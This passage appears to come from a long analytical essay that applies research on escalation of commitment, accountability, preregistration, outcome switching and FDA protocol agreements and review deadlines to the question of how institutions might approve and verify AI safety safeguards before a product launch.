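Replacing the original decision-maker seems to backfire in one set-up, where the initial information is presented as a *real options* analysis. This treats a project as a series of choices, with later chances to expand or abandon it as information arrives. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, found across several studies that people who received the initial information in this form took later bad news more seriously and escalated less. In that setting, keeping the original decision-maker was better than bringing in a new one. People apparently recognised the event that would change the plan because they had thought about it at the outset. This is a mild form of precommitment, since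 nothing forced them to stop.

In a field study, *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that executive turnover predicted the banks' provisions for loan losses. New executives may find it easier to admit a predecessor's mistakes, or they may benefit from declaring bad loans early, while someone else can still be blamed. The study does at least involve real money and careers, which most of the experiments lack.

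A rule written by someone else and a decision-maker with no prior view both helped, and each seems to fail when the old preference influences the decision again. A safety institution therefore can't choose between these two kinds of separation just by picking the stronger one. But an approver who has never formed a view will need someone to explain the system, and four weeks before launch that person will often come from the team that built it.

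### Having to explain the decision

An easier remedy is to keep the same people and the same discretion but make them justify their decisions. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed a large body of experiments and found that this kind of accountability can reduce bias, have no effect or make bias worse. It works best when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know, and which cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision. People who know what the audience wants tend to shift their views towards it, while those who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they did.

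The executives who receive the 91% result for the misuse filter in week three are in the bad version of this situation, because they know what the chief executive hopes to hear and have been promising the launch for months. Asking them to justify their decision in writing may produce a better argument for what they were going to decide anyway.

Evidence from professionals supports the same conclusion. In *Do the Right Thing*, account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could push them towards information acceptable to the people they answered to, and did not always lead them to stress the most accurate information.

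Even the favourable findings on accountability call for caution. Besides the failed replication of Simonson and Staw, two experiments in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?* (Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt, 2023) found that accountability for either process or outcome had no effect on people's tendency to avoid losses. It would be unwise to rely on a duty to explain as the main protection, though adding one takes little effort and leaves a record for outsiders.

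### Bias that people do not notice

Paying a verifier with a conflict of interest to be honest may not remove the bias, because the verifier may not be aware of it. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) compared what people stated publicly with what they judged privately. Affiliation with an interested party shifted both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. Because the public and private answers were consistent with each other, the researchers infer that people believed their own biased assessments.

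Auditors are the familiar case, because the company whose accounts they check also pays them. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the process "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far such conflicts have compromised them. If so, penalties for lying will address only part of the problem, because a tester who sincerely thinks 30 successful attacks were harmless questions isn't lying. Making testers independent of the interested party would help, and so would defining what counts as an attack before anyone has results to interpret.

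### What changes outside the laboratory

Participants in most of these experiments risked imaginary money or very little real money, and had no lasting stake in the outcome. This could bias the results in either direction, because higher stakes could make people more careful or give them a stronger reason to want approval. The use of students may not matter much. When Biyalogorsky and colleagues repeated the control condition of the 1997 experiment on their own participants, 60% stopped, compared with 66% of the original executives, though the new group had only 20 people.

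A single-session experiment also leaves out what people learn from their last decision. Launch managers at NASA, for example, may make many such decisions with the same colleagues. In two recent experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that persisting with a failing project and dropping a promising one too early had different effects on how readily the managers escalated their commitment next time. An approver recently blamed for a needless delay may apply the same written standard differently from one who recently let something bad through.

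A larger gap is that none of the remedies above comes with a test of whether it holds as the launch date gets closer. The nearest evidence is a study of information technology projects by Keil, Mann and Rai, which Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite. The best explanation for escalation in that study was a "completion effect", in which people replaced the goal of making a worthwhile return with the goal of finishing. This suggests that stopping rules would be weakest near the end, but nobody has shown this with a controlled comparison of early and late decisions.

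Most of the experiments also give participants a fixed set of facts. The executives could ignore a stopping rule, but they could not commission a more favourable sales forecast or have the product moved into a category with a lower target. Bank lenders have more influence over the facts. *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) studied commercial lending decisions at an organisation that responded to risky loans with closer monitoring and a change of decision-maker. Both measures reduced escalation, but some lenders avoided them by resisting a downgrade of the borrower's risk rating, and then escalated their commitment to the same borrowers. The usual laboratory design would have missed this displacement to the classification stage because its participants have no rating to protect.

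## Registered and unregistered studies compared

Unlike most participants in the experiments on commitment, researchers can alter their facts by measuring ten outcomes and reporting one, leaving out participants whose results don't fit, or deciding afterwards what a study was meant to test. Since the late 1990s, registries and journals have tried to prevent this by asking researchers to commit to a plan in advance. Anyone can now check those plans against the papers that followed and compare registered studies with unregistered ones.

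A registered plan should prevent *p-hacking* and *HARKing*. P-hacking means making choices about data or analysis based on how they affect the result, usually to bring the p-value below 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known, means presenting a hypothesis that came from the data as if it had come first. *The preregistration revolution* points out that researchers can do either without being dishonest, because hindsight bias makes the mistake hard to avoid. A plan alone does less to prevent *publication bias*, in which significant results are more likely to be published than null results, which show no clear effect.

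### How researchers commit to a plan

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry for trials of treatments for serious diseases. The people running a trial must enter its purpose, its design and the outcomes they will measure (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*). The primary outcome is the main measure of whether the treatment works, and the others are secondary. Many medical journals later made advance registration a condition of publication. The registry does not assess whether a design is good enough, so registration is a weaker commitment than a protocol that a company and a drug regulator have agreed on.

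Psychologists usually use "preregistration" to mean a dated plan that includes the analysis, but the American Economic Association's registry requires only an outline, according to *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024). Researchers can also attach a *pre-analysis plan*, which sets out the hypotheses, variables and statistical tests in detail. About half do, and nobody vets the plans.

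In an ordinary study, researchers plan, collect data, submit a paper, answer the reviewers and publish. In a Registered Report, they submit their plan for review before collecting data, as the textbook chapter *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* shows. Reviewers can then ask for a larger sample while the researchers can still provide one. Once the results are in, reviewers check that the researchers kept to the plan.

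This format is the closest research comes to approving safeguards separately. The accepted method corresponds to the safeguard standard, and the later check corresponds to safeguard verification. In the other formats, researchers mostly approve their own plans.

### Heart and lung trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin looked at 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which were registered in advance, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which were registered in advance, 2 (8%) did.

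Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. A team free to choose its main result afterwards could have called any of these trials a success. That would have brought the total to between 12 and 14 of 25 (48% to 56%), close to the rate before 2000. The exact number depends on whether the two successful trials are among those twelve. This doesn't prove that earlier teams chose their outcomes this way, but they could have, and seven of the 30 earlier papers did not name a primary outcome.

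Medical care also improved between the earlier and later trials, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything. The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had started most of the earlier ones. The share of trials using a placebo barely changed (60% before and 64% after), so Kaplan and Irvin could rule out one rival explanation, that later trials compared treatments with more effective alternatives.

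The earlier trials might also have measured things that were easier to change. By a rough count from the paper's list of trials, 16 of the 30 earlier trials and 4 of the 25 later ones had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery. The rest counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. Among the trials that counted events, 7 of 14 earlier ones showed a benefit and 1 of 21 later ones did, so the change in outcomes explains little of the drop.

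Even so, registration was introduced at the same time for the whole sample, so no analysis of these 55 trials can separate its effect from those of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they cannot show causation. Evidence from other medical trials conflicts. Brodeur and colleagues cite work by Oostrom, who found that preregistration requirements reduced the bias in favour of a sponsor's drug. They also cite an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys, who found no change in p-values near the significance threshold after medical journals began to require registration.

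### Positive results in psychology

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. They recorded whether the results supported the first hypothesis in each paper. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Researchers may choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they already doubt, or to repeat a finding they distrust. That could explain the low figure for Registered Reports, but not why the figure for ordinary studies is so high. Suppose a study has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there. If a share *t* of all hypotheses are true, the share of positive results is 0.9*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*). A rate of 44% then means that about 46% of the hypotheses are true, which is believable. No value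 of *t* gives 96%, because even if every hypothesis were true, only 90% of the studies would find support. Psychology studies are often much less sensitive than this example assumes, so many null results must have gone unpublished or been turned into positive ones before publication.

Some of the 96% comes from Scheel and colleagues counting partial support as positive, as *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) points out. Its own comparison, which had a very different result, matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 unregistered ones on related topics from the same year and left out Registered Reports. The paper also summarises earlier comparisons by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues, both of which mixed Registered Reports with ordinary preregistered studies.

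| Comparison | Registered studies in the sample | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered Reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both formats | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both formats | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary preregistration only | 69% | 68% |

Among registered studies, positive results are rarest where every study was a Registered Report and most common where none was. Outside review and early acceptance seem to lower the rate more than a plan alone does. However, the four teams counted results differently. For the preregistered studies in the bottom row, van den Akker and colleagues counted the results that matched hypotheses in the plan. For the unregistered studies, they counted nearly every result in the paper, including minor ones that may never have been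 predictions. This probably lowered the unregistered figure, so there could be a real difference despite the tie.

However, the preregistered studies were better prepared. Of these, 55% had used a power analysis (a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect), compared with 23% of the others. Their median sample was 216 people, compared with 116 for the others. But the preregistered studies had all won a badge or a $1,000 prize for preregistering, and researchers who seek such rewards may be more careful anyway.

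The same doubt applies to ratings of quality. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues asked 353 researchers to review papers from a set of 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparison articles (*Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports*, 2021). On a scale of differences from −4 to +4, the Registered Reports scored about one point higher for the rigour of their methods (0.99) and analysis (0.97), and 0.66 higher for overall quality. They scored about the same on novelty (0.13) and creativity (0.22), which goes against the common worry that early commitment makes research dull. The Center for Open Science described the study as observational in its announcement, *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). The center promotes the format, and some of its staff worked on the study.

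Random assignment would deal with most of these doubts. *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek, 2022) proposed a randomised trial of Registered Reports, in which chance rather than the authors' character would decide who used the format. Until such a trial has results, the gap between 44% and 96% is good evidence that ordinary publishing distorts the record, but weaker evidence of how much of that distortion Registered Reports remove.

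### Registration with and without a detailed plan

Economists often register a trial without writing a detailed plan, so their papers show the effect of registration alone. Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. They counted 83 of the articles as preregistered, 44 with a pre-analysis plan and 39 without.

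Their main method was a *caliper test*, which compares the number of results that just reach significance with the number that just miss it. If results are reported honestly, they should not pile up just past the threshold. The share of results on the significant side was only 2 percentage points lower in registered trials than in unregistered ones, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.45). The team also estimated publication bias, and found that a significant result was 1.65 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one if the trial was registered, and 1.67 times as likely if it wasn't.

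Registered trials with a detailed plan had a share of results on the favourable side of the 5% significance threshold about 10 percentage points lower than registered trials without one. Their publication bias was also lower, at 1.38 compared with 2.09. At the 10% significance level, the caliper test showed no difference.

In a footnote, Brodeur and colleagues compared trials that had a plan with *unregistered* trials, and the caliper test no longer showed an advantage. Part of the 10-point gap therefore exists because trials registered without a plan did unusually badly. One possible explanation, which they raise as a question for future work, is that some researchers register for the credential and avoid writing down anything that would restrict them. Trials with a plan still had the lowest estimated publication bias of the three groups.

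The test also had little room to find an improvement, because randomised trials in economics show less p-hacking than other kinds of economic research. The team's own plan did not include the comparison of detailed plans with bare registration. They added it after suggestions from colleagues and label it exploratory. It uses fewer than 50 articles in each group, so the 10-point figure could change considerably in a larger sample.

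### Outcome switching and the journals' replies

Registration records a trial's planned outcomes in a public database, but researchers can still report different ones in the paper, which is called *outcome switching*. In 2009 Mathieu and colleagues compared published trials with their registry entries. Of 323 trials, only 147 had registered a clear primary outcome before the study ended. Among those 147, the published outcomes of 46 (31%) differed from the registered ones. The team could judge the effect of the change in 23 of these cases, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result.

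Ten years later, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, reported an attempt to correct the research record as new trials were published. For six weeks in late 2015, they checked every trial in five leading medical journals against its protocol or registry entry. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline that lets authors change outcomes after a trial starts if they declare the change and give reasons. The team therefore counted any declared change as correct reporting.

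Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) still had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without identifying them as new. The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* printed most of those it received, after an average of 150 days.

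Editors gave several reasons for not acting. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although they had published unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* also said that interested readers could compare the paper with the protocol. That comparison took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", because a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor one. That is true, but CONSORT already allows for this, and an editor who believes a change improved the trial has no reason to leave it out of the paper.

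*Annals* had a better argument when it said that the discrepancies it had reviewed would not change anyone's reading of the trials. COMPare counted discrepancies but did not measure how much they mattered. The *New England Journal* correctly reported 27 of its 28 planned primary outcomes, yet 20 of its 22 trials needed a letter. The 87% figure therefore overstates how often readers would have reached the wrong conclusion about a treatment, but it is a fair measure of how often nobody enforced the plan. The registry had locked the outcomes, and the journals could have checked them but mostly treated that as someone else's job. *JAMA* told the team that inaccurate registry entries were more an issue for the people who oversee registries.

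### Undisclosed changes and vague plans

Psychologists also depart from their plans without saying so. *Comparing dream to reality* checked 27 studies against their plans, all from articles that *Psychological Science* had published with a preregistration badge between 2015 and 2017. Two studies followed the plan completely, and in one the authors disclosed every change. The other 24 each had at least one change that the authors hadn't fully disclosed, most often to the statistical analysis (13 studies) or to the rules for excluding participants (12).

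Many of these changes were probably innocent. Some authors explained that reviewers had asked for them, and others had thought that removing duplicate internet addresses was too routine to mention. One team disclosed that it had tested 81 children instead of 80. Changes to the hypotheses are harder to excuse. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology*, which covers 459 preregistrations, found that 52% of the studies assessed had left out a planned hypothesis, 57% had added one, and 18% had changed a hypothesis's predicted direction.

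Newer work has not resolved the problem. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues examined 300 psychology studies in 2024 and found inconsistencies mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusion rules. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, a summary of this research programme presented at the 2025 Peer Review Congress, said that preregistration had become established even though evidence that it prevents bias "has been lacking".

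Researchers can avoid deviating from a plan by writing a vague one. Brodeur and colleagues contrast a plan to measure "health outcomes" with one to measure the incidence of cardiac arrest. Almost any medical result would fit the first. In their sample, vague registrations covered 74% of the results later published, and specific ones covered 68%. Researchers with vague plans would therefore have scored higher on how well they kept to them.

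People who check plans can unintentionally make this worse. *Comparing dream to reality* gave authors the benefit of the doubt wherever a plan was too vague to contradict the paper, and its assessors acknowledge that this was unfair to authors who had been precise. They also had to exclude 11 of the original 38 plans, four because they could not tell which document was the final plan and seven because the plans lacked basic details, usually the statistical analysis. Similarly, if a regulator ranked AI developers by how often they met their own safeguard standards, the ranking would reward those with the vaguest standards.

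### Plans written after the results

The date on a plan shows when a researcher filed it, but not what the researcher already knew. In 2018 the psychologist Yuki Yamada described how a researcher could run a study, look at the results and only then file the "plan". He called this PARKing (preregistering after the results are known). A Registered Report does not rule this out, since a dishonest author could submit a finished study as a proposal. But doing so is riskier, because reviewers may ask for a change to the method that the author can no longer make.

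Some late registration is done openly. The American Economic Association's journals have required researchers to register field experiments since January 2018, but only 35% of the test statistics in those journals came from trials registered before they ended. Researchers must provide a registration number when they submit the paper, so they can comply after seeing their results. Brodeur and colleagues counted 83 articles as preregistered if the trial was registered before its end date, but only 29 of them had registered before the trial began.

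A well-known case from 2024 involved some of preregistration's leading supporters. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues, including Brian Nosek, published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* about new findings from four laboratories that used large samples, preregistration and open methods. They reported that 86% of attempts to replicate those findings succeeded, and presented this as evidence that such practices work. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer questioned whether the team had preregistered that analysis.

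The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. According to its notice, the authors had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the title's claim, though they wrote in the article that they had, and they had selected outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The authors agreed that the statements about preregistration were wrong for the project as a whole, but disputed the other concerns.

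The retraction removes one piece of evidence that the practices improve replication, but it does not show that they fail to. It also shows a gap that a registry alone cannot close. The laboratories had preregistered individual experiments, but the headline result came from combining them, and nobody had decided beforehand how to do that. A safety team could leave the same gap by setting the pass mark for each of ten tests in advance and deciding afterwards how many passes are enough.

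### A good plan for a bad theory

In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Szollosi and colleagues argue that preregistration doesn't address psychology's main weakness, which is its theories. A test tells us about a theory only if the theory clearly implies the prediction. If it does, the researcher has little freedom to change the prediction later, so preregistration adds little. If the theory allows many predictions, choosing one in advance will not make the test informative.

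Suppose a theory holds that stress harms memory, without specifying what kind of stress or memory. A researcher could preregister a test of whether loud noise impairs memory for word lists, find no effect, and get the same result the following year in a preregistered test of a different kind of stress and memory. Even if both plans were flawless, neither failure would be strong evidence against the theory. Safeguard standards have the same weakness when passing the test has little to do with preventing harm.

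Supporters of preregistration reply that writing a plan makes researchers think. The higher rate of power analyses in preregistered studies fits this, but an earlier study by Bakker and colleagues counts against it. Plans written on templates that recommended a power analysis were more likely to include one but did not lead to larger samples, so researchers can fill in that section without changing how they work.

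A better reply is that bad theories can fail when the tests are fair. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, argues that science progresses by being wrong, and that researchers have few chances to discover their errors when nearly every hypothesis in the literature succeeds. Parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities, is a useful example because most scientists think its central theory is false. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, report that the field had a prototype of Registered Reports long before mainstream psychology did, and that those reports contained fewer significant results than traditional articles. Their new study extends the comparison to a registry that opened in 2012 and has received almost a hundred submissions.

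Registering a plan does not fix a bad theory, but it can stop researchers from crediting the theory with successes it hasn't earned. Szollosi and colleagues are still right that a failed prediction doesn't show what to believe instead. In a safety institution, somebody has to ask whether the standard measures the right thing, and the people who check compliance with it are badly placed to do so.

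### Effective plans and empty ones

Outside review before the results exist has the strongest evidence behind it. Registered Reports differ from ordinary preregistration mainly in having that review and a promise of publication, and they show a much larger drop in positive results. The comparisons don't show whether the review or the promise matters more, which is a problem for safety institutions because they can copy only the review. Hardwicke and Ioannidis, cited in *Comparing dream to reality*, also found that some journals had not made the accepted plans for Registered Reports available, so outsiders could not check them.

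A plan also has to be detailed enough to rule out some choices. The economics data support detailed plans over registration alone, but they do not show which details matter. Brodeur and colleagues found no clear link between how specific a registration was and p-hacking (p = 0.27). Trials whose authors had discussed statistical power had lower publication bias (1.38 compared with 1.77), though the caliper test found no such advantage. The safest reading is that a plan should fix whatever would otherwise be easiest to adjust, which for a trial means the primary outcome, when and how to measure it, whom to exclude and when to stop collecting data.

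Then somebody other than the author has to compare the plan with the paper. COMPare's results suggest that journals will not do this just because they have endorsed a guideline. Brodeur and colleagues suggest sending the plan to referees along with the paper, or having staff check it once the journal is ready to accept the paper, as some journals already do with data. The second option takes less work, because journals reject most submissions. The checker should allow changes that the authors declare and explain. Otherwise researchers have a reason to hide sensible corrections, or to write a plan so vague that it never needs any.

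None of the comparisons shows what would happen if detailed plans became compulsory. The economists who wrote plans mostly did so by choice, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that the link between plans and credible results might not hold if plans were mandatory. People who now register without a plan would have to attach one, and they could attach a long document that still leaves the important choices open.

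## Agreed trial protocols and deadlines in drug approval

A drug company can spend years on a trial and then learn that the regulator no longer thinks it measured the right thing. Since 1997, US law has let companies agree with the regulator on what a trial should measure before the trial starts, through a procedure called the *Special Protocol Assessment*.

The company sends its protocol to the US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, and asks whether the trial could support an approval. The question covers the trial's size, its design and its *endpoints*, the outcomes that will count as success. The FDA aims to answer within 45 days and puts any agreement in writing. If it doesn't agree, the company can run the trial anyway, respond in writing or ask for a meeting.

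When the FDA agrees to a trial protocol, it decides what evidence would be good enough before anyone knows whether trials of the drug will produce it. The agreement doesn't guarantee approval, because the FDA must later judge the results, weigh the side effects and decide what the label should tell doctors. Unlike a safeguard such as a misuse filter, an agreed protocol protects patients only by keeping bad drugs off the market.

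Once the trial has begun, neither side can change the agreement alone, except that the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug can do so over "a substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness" of the drug, if the issue came to light after testing began. That wording does not prevent the FDA from changing the agreement after the trial has succeeded. In a draft revision of its guidance, the FDA repeated that it is not bound by these agreements and explained for the first time when it might revoke one, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Special Protocol Assessment Draft Guidance Adds Biosimilars*.

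The FDA has rescinded under 1% of the more than 1,000 agreements issued since 1997, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Releases Final Guidance for Special Protocol Assessments*. That figure probably makes the promise look firmer than it is, because a company needs the promise only if its trial succeeds and the FDA has since changed its mind about the endpoint. Most trials don't meet both conditions. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* argues that every rescission makes the scheme less valuable, especially when the study is complete or nearly complete.

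### Amarin's rescinded agreement

Amarin sells Vascepa, a purified fish-oil drug that lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The FDA had approved it for people with very high levels, and Amarin wanted to sell it to a much larger group, people on statins whose levels were only moderately high. In a Special Protocol Assessment for a trial called ANCHOR, the FDA agreed that the primary endpoint would be the change in triglycerides. The agency also wanted REDUCE-IT, a much larger trial that would count heart attacks, strokes and deaths, to be well under way before Amarin applied.

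In 2011 Amarin announced that Vascepa had met the ANCHOR endpoint. Meanwhile, large trials of other drugs that lower triglycerides were failing to show fewer heart attacks. In October 2013 an advisory panel voted nine to two against approving the wider use before REDUCE-IT had finished. The FDA rescinded the agreement later that month, less than two months before its decision was due. BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013) reported that the agency no longer considered a change in triglycerides sufficient to "establish the effectiveness" of a drug for reducing cardiovascular risk in these patients.

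Amarin told investors that the panel would have favoured approval if the FDA had asked it about the use that the agreement supported. The company's first appeal failed on procedural grounds (FDAnews' *FDA Rejects Amarin’s Appeal on Vascepa ANCHOR SPA*). In January 2014 the reviewing division declined to reinstate the agreement, saying that Amarin's evidence supported testing whether Vascepa prevents heart attacks, as the REDUCE-IT trial was already doing (RTTNews' *Amarin Reports FDA Response To ANCHOR SPA Agreement Reinstatement Request* (2014)). The FDA's Office of New Drugs later turned down a further appeal (BioCentury's *Vascepa icosapent ethyl regulatory update*). Every appeal went to another part of the FDA, so nobody outside the agency ruled on whether it had sufficient grounds to rescind the agreement.

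In REDUCE-IT, which produced its results in 2018, the risk of a cardiovascular event was about 25% lower on Vascepa than on a mineral-oil placebo. In December 2019 the FDA approved the drug for reducing that risk. Some researchers suspect that the mineral oil harmed the placebo group, which would exaggerate the benefit. The benefit hardly depended on the triglyceride level that patients reached, so the FDA was probably right that triglycerides were a poor guide to the drug's benefit. Still, the drug seems to work, and some patients who could have benefited waited six years.

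Amarin's agreement with the FDA was not very binding, since it failed when the company most needed it. The FDA demanded more than it had agreed to after the results were good, as the approver in Henry and Ottaviani's model can always do.

### Aducanumab's change of endpoint

The FDA's most disputed recent approval was for aducanumab, a Biogen antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen designed its two main trials around a clinical endpoint, a score for memory and daily functioning. It stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. After analysing more data, the company reported that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than patients on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit.

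In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven said no, and the other was uncertain. They objected that two trials of the same design had produced conflicting results, and that the case for the drug depended on an analysis done after both had stopped. An FDA official told the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate for effectiveness.

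On 7 June 2021, the date its decision was due, the FDA approved aducanumab because the drug reduced amyloid. The agency used *accelerated approval*, which lets it conditionally approve a drug for a serious disease based on a *surrogate*, such as a scan or blood test, that is reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that the benefit is real.

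The FDA accepted that the clinical benefit was still uncertain, but reasoned that the drug consistently cleared plaques, with more cleared at higher doses, and that patients had no treatment for the underlying disease. Three of the agency's advisers resigned. *Written Testimony of Reshma Ramachandran* objected that plaque clearance was an unvalidated surrogate and that the FDA's advisers had raised significant safety concerns.

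In December 2022, after an investigation, staff of two House committees called the FDA's approval process "rife with irregularities". They found that the FDA had considered the drug for ordinary approval for nine months and then switched to accelerated approval after a three-week review. They also criticised the FDA for working unusually closely with Biogen. The FDA replied that it had based its decision on the data and that frequent contact with companies is part of its job. In January 2025 the health department's inspector general raised concerns about three of the 24 accelerated approvals it had examined, including this drug's.

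The FDA's 2021 decision to accept amyloid reduction as a surrogate looks sounder now than it did then. A later trial of a similar antibody, lecanemab, found 27% slower decline alongside the loss of plaques. This result supports the surrogate, but it does not justify how the FDA adopted it, because the agency did not have that evidence when it decided.

A Special Protocol Assessment would not have prevented the switch. Such an agreement can fix a trial's endpoint, but the law lets the FDA choose an approval pathway that relies on a different one. The switch resembles outcome switching in published trials, except that the FDA announced it. The timing fits the idea that pressure grows near a deadline, though the same officials might have made the same choice with another year.

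### Starting the confirmatory trial first

The FDA gave Biogen nine years to complete its confirmatory trial of aducanumab, as *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* notes. Medicare largely refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and few patients took it. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would give up the drug and end the trial, which will therefore not establish whether the approval was right. The company said its decision was not based on safety or effectiveness.

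Confirmatory evidence often arrives late. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* found that companies were late or behind schedule with 40% of the studies they owed the FDA for accelerated approvals, and with 61% of those they owed the European regulator under a similar scheme. It argues that companies have little to lose once a drug is on sale, because regulators rarely use their powers to enforce these obligations.

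Meanwhile, patients take the drug and its risks become clearer. Of 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020, the FDA later took safety action on 69% (*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*). These actions ranged from adding precautions to a label to withdrawing a drug from the market, so the figure doesn't show that the FDA should have rejected most of these drugs.

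In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must also report on the trial's progress every six months, and the FDA can withdraw an approval more quickly if the trial fails. The agency has used both powers. In February 2024 it withdrew the cancer drug Pepaxto under the new procedure. The next month it turned down two applications from Regeneron for odronextamab, a lymphoma drug. Regeneron said the only obstacle was enrolment in the confirmatory trials.

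Regeneron's case is good evidence that a regulator can enforce a requirement on a company that wants approval. The FDA withheld approval even though it had raised no objection to the drug's safety or effectiveness. The requirement was easier to enforce because compliance was simple to check and Regeneron had a strong reason to comply while approval was pending.

A company could still try to satisfy the rule by enrolling a few patients and then slowing down. To prevent this, the FDA proposed in January 2025 draft guidance that a trial should generally count as under way only if it has enrolled patients, has a realistic completion date, and is backed by plans that make timely completion likely. Neither the law nor the draft guidance limits which surrogate the FDA may accept. Under the same law, the FDA could have approved aducanumab based on its effect on amyloid as soon as Biogen's confirmatory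 trial was properly under way.

### Approvals that pile up before a deadline

US drug reviews have had firm deadlines since 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for faster decisions. The FDA must decide 90% of applications on time, or it risks losing funding for staff. The deadline is six months for *priority* drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments. For standard drugs, it was twelve months at first and ten after 1997.

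Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. For each month of review, they estimated the approval rate among drugs still awaiting approval. Among priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the rate in month six was eight times the rate in month four and twelve times the rate in month eight. Before the deadlines, the rate in month six was low.

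The 1997 change in the deadline is a better test because the peak in approvals should move with it. The table shows the approval rate for standard drugs relative to a common baseline.

| Deadline in force | Month 10 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| Ten months | 7.8 | 3.8 |

The peak moved after the deadline changed. The rise in month ten is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the fall between months ten and twelve in the bottom row could be.

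Whether these approvals are less safe is much more contested. In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline, compared with 3% of other drugs, were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a *black-box warning*, the most serious kind on a US drug label. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's head of drug evaluation, replied that the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready" (KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*). The FDA also said it could not reproduce the figures.

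Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's own records had also missed many. In the corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. Those percentages work out to about 13 problem drugs near deadlines and 11 elsewhere, so the gap remains but depends on few drugs. If three of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be 12% and 6%.

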